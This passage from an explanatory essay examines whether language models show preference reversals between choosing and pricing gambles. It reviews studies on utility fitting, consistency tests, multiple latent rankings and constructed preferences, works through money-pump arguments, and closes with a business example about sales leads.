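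Only the four older models answered both kinds of question, because the two newest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were asked to vote but not to state a maximum. The newest models voted much more sensibly. At $3,000, they voted yes 0% and 8% of the time, respectively.

### Working out a price from choices

Researchers can also infer what a model would pay from its choices, without asking it for a price. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and six other features, including the view, the floor and access to a private club. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choices. If club access made a room as attractive as a discount of HK$849, the model's implied willingness to pay for access was HK$849.

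That was the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of hotel guests. All three models valued a harbour view less than the guests did.

These values depended heavily on how the prompt presented the rooms. Llama's implied value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the prompt no longer mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. Swapping the order of the two rooms changed GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365. Several smaller models almost always chose the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices, so Reusens and colleagues could not derive sensible values for them.

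This study has choices but no stated prices, so by itself it can't show a disagreement between the two. Llama 3.3 70B also priced hotel rooms in Ford and colleagues' study, but those rooms differed only in star rating, which was not one of the features in the present study. Asking the same models how much extra they would pay for club access would provide the missing prices.

A result from Reusens and colleagues suggests why a plain choice task might have turned up more reversals in Ford and colleagues' study. When they described the user as a student travelling on as small a budget as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room in every pair, regardless of the rooms' other features. The model can't use this rule to estimate the most the student would pay for a better room, because that requires weighing comfort against money. If it named a maximum well above the better room's price,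 its stated values could favour a room it would never choose for this user. This would resemble the prominence effect in people.

Some other research compares "stated" with "revealed" preferences, which is a different contrast from choice versus valuation. In a procedure that *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes, a model first picks the more important of two abstract values, for all pairs of 16 values. It then chooses what to do in 3,000 concrete dilemmas, and a rating system calculates which values those choices favour. Both parts consist of choices, so a mismatch would show that context matters, but it wouldn't show whether choosing and valuing give different answers.

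## Does a reversal show that a model has no single underlying utility?

A reversal shows that no single utility function can reproduce all of a model's answers. It doesn't show that the model has no underlying utility, because one of the two tasks could be a poor measure of it. If a model reliably chooses the P-bet and reliably prices the $-bet higher, at least one of these claims is false:

1. The model has one utility function, which ranks the two gambles the same way whatever the question.
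2. Its choices follow that ranking, apart from random errors that favour neither gamble.
3. Its prices follow the same ranking, again apart from such errors.

The argument also assumes that the model prefers more money to less, and that the mismatch is more than noise and tied prices. The published averages for models don't fully establish the second assumption. Ford and colleagues reason similarly about their finding that no single dollar utility fits models' answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the user's preferences fit one utility, answers to at least one of the study's two kinds of question must sometimes give a wrong estimate of it, but the test doesn't show which kind.

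### What a consistency test can prove

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses representation theorems to explain what tests of this sort can establish in general. A representation theorem shows that a set of answers obeys certain rules, or axioms, if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, could have produced those answers. Afriat's theorem, for example, does this for purchases at different prices and incomes.

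If a model passes such a test, some utility function could explain its answers, and no further test of the same answers can show otherwise. But many utility functions usually fit, so passing doesn't reveal which one the model has or rule out a terrible one.

The restriction to the same answers matters for reversals. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average scores were above 0.997 on an index with a maximum of 1. A model could do just as well on choices between gambles and still reverse its preferences when it prices them. Its average prices could never contradict one another, since any list of prices puts the gambles in some order. The conflict appears only when the choices and prices are analyzed together.

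If a model fails a consistency test, no objective of the kind being tested fits all its answers. The failure doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether a looser standard would fit them all. Andrews points out that expected utility theory, for instance, rules out a dislike of unknown odds, which some people might want a cautious system to have. A reversal is harder to accommodate with a looser standard, because if the prices are true certainty equivalents, they contradict the choice under any stable ranking of gambles and sums of money, whether or not it follows expected utility theory.

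### Why a good fit to choices can't settle the question

The best-known evidence that models have utilities comes entirely from choices. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and asked which state the model would prefer.

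They then fitted a utility to each model's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the number in brackets to a probability using the bell curve. It gives 50% when the averages are equal and 84% when the top and bottom of the fraction are equal.

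The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

This work could not have detected a conflict between choices and prices, because its formula does not include prices. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 84% of the time but always prices the $-bet higher. The fitted utility ranks the P-bet higher and predicts new choices well. It would be the same if the model always priced the P-bet higher.

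Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Larger models came closer to this, but the lottery utilities were also derived from choices. The imaginary player who gives probability a weight of 1.3 in choices and 0.9 in prices obeys expected utility theory within each task, so she would pass this check too.

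Adding sure sums of money to the list of outcomes would be of limited help, because a researcher could then work out a certainty equivalent for each gamble, but only the one implied by choices. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, almost all of the reversals that appeared when people stated their values directly disappeared when the same people's values were inferred from choices.

Even among choices, a utility that fits one set of options may not extend to similar ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each to make seven-step ladders. They kept the 100 ladders that passed quality checks, which required GPT-5.5 to recover the intended order. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, it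 should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose a ladder's statement less often as the statement gets better.

Models kept the right order across all seven steps in 59.5% of cases on average, according to a summary by MINT Lab, which ran the study. Reasoning raised the figure from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.3% to 58.2% for the small GPT-5.4 Nano. Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off. One small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, so a low score doesn't mean that a model's preferences are mostly disordered. Still, the results show that a good fit to a fixed list is weaker evidence of a general utility than it looks.

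### One of the tasks may be biased

The simplest way to keep a single utility is to suppose that one of the tasks distorts it. If the distortion is regular, a researcher could correct for it. The player with weights of 1.3 and 0.9 prices the P-bet at $3.60 and the $-bet at $5.54. Multiplying each price by the probability of winning raised to the power 0.4, the difference between her two weights, gives corrected prices of $3.43 and $2.30, which agree with her choice of the P-bet.

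But the correction works equally well in the other direction. A researcher could instead trust her prices, treat the choice weight of 1.3 as the distortion, and conclude that she really prefers the $-bet. Both accounts fit all the answers, so deciding between them requires evidence from outside the two tasks.

Most of the reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman sorted in people involved an overpriced $-bet, which is a reason to trust people's choices over their prices. But they judged the prices against other choices, so their result can't settle which task is biased. There is also a case for trusting a model's prices, since the price may be the more careful answer if the model calculates expected value when it names a price but goes by impression when it chooses.

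One possible outside check is whether the utility fitted to a model's choices affects anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

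Zhou and Ackerman then had the model write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for an imaginary competition. They told it that if its work won, a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the two versions without knowing which was written for the high-ranked outcome.

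| What the prompt changed | How often judges preferred that version, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize instead of none | 40.5% |

The high-ranked prizes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Even a prize of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. The models could have written better, because an appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Harmful prizes lowered the quality, so the models didn't ignore the prizes altogether. When Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason before writing the essays, the result didn't change.

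So a utility can predict a model's choices almost perfectly and still have no visible effect on how well the model performs. This undermines the idea that choices reveal what the model "really" wants and that prices are the only distorted measure. But the study didn't include the strongest models available, and a model may have no reason to think that an imaginary sponsor will pay. Safety training could explain the response to harmful prizes even if the models gave the other prizes no weight. The study also provides no evidence in favour of prices, because nobody has run the same test with utilities derived from stated prices.

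### The utility may depend on the question

Another option is to accept both answers as accurate and drop the assumption that the utility is the same in both tasks. A choice question might put the model in the role of an adviser, who worries about recommending a bet that pays nothing eight times in nine. A price question might put it in the role of a seller, who worries about letting a chance at $40 go too cheaply. People also respond differently in different roles, as a lawyer does when representing different sides.

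Andrews's advice on testing gives this view some support. He recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role, since it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. On this reading, a reversal could reflect an unsurprising difference between two roles.

If every prompt can have its own utility function, this idea is compatible with any set of answers. It can be tested only if a few functions are enough to predict answers to new questions. For example, one weight on probability might account for all 28 choices between the main pairs in the 2026 reversal study, and another for all the prices. That would be a finding about how models answer, but it would describe two utilities rather than a single underlying one.

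A change of role also doesn't justify every difference. Andrews treats a contradiction between two wordings of the same formal problem as a genuine violation. Switching from a choice question to a price question is somewhere between a change of role and a change of wording. If both questions are about what is best for the same user, a model that serves the user well should rank the options the same way in both, because the user's interests haven't changed.

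### Several rankings may coexist in one model

A model learns from text by millions of people with conflicting values, so it may have more than one coherent ranking and use different ones on different calls. The forum post that reported the reversals, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, calls this possibility "mode mixture".

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single underlying utility explains models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The comparisons in two sets had right answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two sets called for judgment (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit).

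Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the answers. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, then under a large family of noise models it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule far more often than chance could explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one prompt wording and one order of options at a time. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

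This result does not directly rule out the utilities in *Utility Engineering*. The rule holds when the noise is the same for every item, but *Utility Engineering* lets each outcome have a different amount. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. By the paper's formula, the model chooses A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C only 74% of the time. That breaks the rule, although the averages form a single ranking. But uneven noise can't produce a circle like the one with the athlete, because the option with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time.

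Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings. It assumes that each answer mostly follows one ranking, drawn at random, with some rankings more likely than others. In most cases it predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and the gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for the moral dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B needed one for those and about three for jokes. In nine of the 28 combinations, one ranking was enough or almost enough. Since violations of the rule were widespread, something other than multiple rankings must cause at least some of them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish multiple rankings from noise that affects several comparisons together.

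A model can also produce multiple rankings without having multiple sets of values. On the population task, for example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

A mixture of consistent modes can't explain preference reversals if the mixture stays the same for choices and prices. For example, a model might have a cautious mode and a bold mode, each perfectly consistent. The cautious mode chooses the P-bet and prices it higher, and the bold mode does the same with the $-bet.

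| How often the cautious mode answers | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of choices, 80% of prices | 16% | 16% |
| 80% of choices, 50% of prices | 40% | 10% |

In the first row, separate calls often conflict because they come from different modes, but the two kinds of reversal are equally common. Standard reversals outnumber the other kind only when the question changes the mixture, as in the second row. The second row's figures happen to be close to the 2026 study's averages at the lowest reasoning setting (38.9% and 9.5%), but many other combinations would fit those averages.

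Multiple rankings alone don't explain why models mostly reverse in one direction. The question must also make some rankings more likely than others, which would again make utility depend on the question. Chawla and colleagues' data contain no valuations, so they can't show whether the question has this effect.

### There may be no preference until someone asks

In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic argued that people often don't have a ready-made preference to report, so they work one out when they need it, using whatever the question makes easy. On this view, neither the choice nor the price distorts a true preference, because no such preference existed beforehand.

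This description seems to fit a language model that receives each question in a separate call. The model has no record of any earlier valuation and generates each answer from the prompt. It may have no firm preference between two gambles with similar expected values, yet the experiment requires it to pick one and then price both.

Models often decline to rank things when they can. *Mind the Gap* compared 24 models' rankings of abstract values with their choices in concrete dilemmas. When models could answer that two values mattered equally or that it depended, they did so in between 48.2% and 100% of their answers about abstract values. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, many models gave them there too, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to around zero or below. A forced-choice format would have turned all of these answers into apparent preferences.

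Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a model is indifferent between two gambles, adding 50 cents to one of the prizes should make it choose that gamble. If it has no ranking of the two, the extra money may make no difference. A utility function gives every option a number, so it can represent indifference but not a missing comparison. A model with gaps of this kind would lack a single utility even if the comparisons it could make were all consistent.

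However, models don't seem to make up all their preferences on the spot. In *Mind the Gap*, leaving out neutral answers raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's answers about abstract values and its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. The preferences it did state were therefore a fairly good guide to what it chose elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity when it read about a single outcome, so something related to value is present before the model compares outcomes. In larger models, these predictions accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

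The idea of constructed preferences is also hard to test without an account of how the construction works. If a model always builds its choices one way and its prices another, the result looks the same as a utility that depends on the question. But a stable utility for each kind of question should stay the same when irrelevant details such as wording or layout change, whereas a preference built from whatever is prominent in the prompt could shift.

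### Working through the money pump

Critics often argue that inconsistent preferences expose an agent to a money pump, like the one Lichtenstein and Slovic's students heard about. An agent might price the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3.50, but choose the P-bet over the $-bet. It would then lose $1.50 each time it bought the $-bet for $5, swapped it for the P-bet, and sold the P-bet for $3.50.

This works only if the stated prices hold for buying as well as selling. In the reversal study, models gave selling prices, but in the first step the agent has to buy. The loss is the difference between the agent's buying price for the $-bet and its selling price for the P-bet. If the most it would pay for the $-bet is $3.20, the trader makes no profit. But the small models that Tak and colleagues tested gave buying prices above their selling prices for household goods. If the same were true of gambles,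 the loss would be more than $1.50.

A shorter version avoids the problem. Suppose the agent owns the $-bet. It swaps the $-bet for the trader's P-bet, which it prefers, and then sells the P-bet back for $3.50. The trader gets the $-bet for $3.50, although the agent would not have sold it directly for less than $5. With the $4 and $40 prizes, the $-bet pays $4.44 on average, so the trader gains an average of 94 cents. This version uses only selling prices and a choice, but the trader isn't guaranteed a profit and can't repeat the trade until the agent has another $-bet.

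Both versions assume that the agent would act on its stated choice when it already owns one of the gambles, and that it doesn't notice that the trades form a series. People who lost money to such trades soon became consistent. A model that sees the whole history might do the same, or might refuse the first trade because it can see that the series would lose money. A model that handles each trade in a separate call can't learn from its losses or foresee the later trades.

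The trader also needs the agent's answers to be reasonably stable. If the agent swaps the $-bet for the P-bet only 80% of the time, and the trader buys back the $-bet for $5 whenever the agent refuses, the trader's average profit falls to $1.20 a round.

Noise can also let a trader profit from an agent. An agent with one stable utility might price the same gamble at $4.20 in one call and $3.80 in the next, and a trader who sells the agent the gamble at the first price and buys it back at the second makes 40 cents. So losing money to a trader doesn't prove that an agent lacks a single utility.

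Andrews reports that in 2025 Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed money pumps against models, along with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. They also tried to remove the weaknesses by correcting the models' outputs. Their money pumps exploit circular preferences, whereas the one above exploits a conflict between a choice and two prices. Finding a profitable sequence of trades in a model's answers is also easier than getting the model to complete them.

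*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that calculates how likely each word is to come next, as language models do, must have circular preferences when asked to choose, which makes it open to a money pump. If this is right, no amount of training can remove the weakness completely. But proving that a circle exists doesn't show how easily a trader could find it or how much money the model would lose. Circles were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

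Buchanan and Foster point out that a trader who exploits a model's circular choices takes money from the person the model is acting for, not from the model.

### When one model both recommends and prices

A reversal can cause trouble even when no trader is involved. The post on the 2026 study gives the example of a small business that uses a model to sort its sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling A first, but when someone asks in a separate session what each lead should sell for, it prices B higher.

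The post describes the leads as equal in expected value, but A is worth $240 on average and B $280. Each answer is therefore defensible by itself. Calling A first suits a business that needs steady income, and pricing B higher reflects its higher average value. Acting on both answers causes a problem. Suppose the model sets minimum prices of $230 for A and $270 for B, and a competitor offers $250 for either. The business sells A, the lead it was told to call first, and keeps B.

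The post advises anyone who uses a model for both recommendations and prices to test the two together, because each can look reasonable alone. It also warns against relying on the highest reasoning setting, which reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. The advice to test also applies to scores, bids and cut-offs. If a program filters options by score and then asks the model to choose from what remains, it may already have discarded the one the model would have chosen.

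A developer can also avoid asking the model for both answers. The owner of the business could decide how much risk to accept, and the model could estimate only each lead's chance of success and the value of the job. Ordinary code could calculate both the ranking and the selling prices from one formula. The ranking and prices would agree as long as the code used the same estimates for both, since a second request to the model might return different estimates. The estimates could still be wrong, but the business would no longer sell the lead it most wanted to keep.
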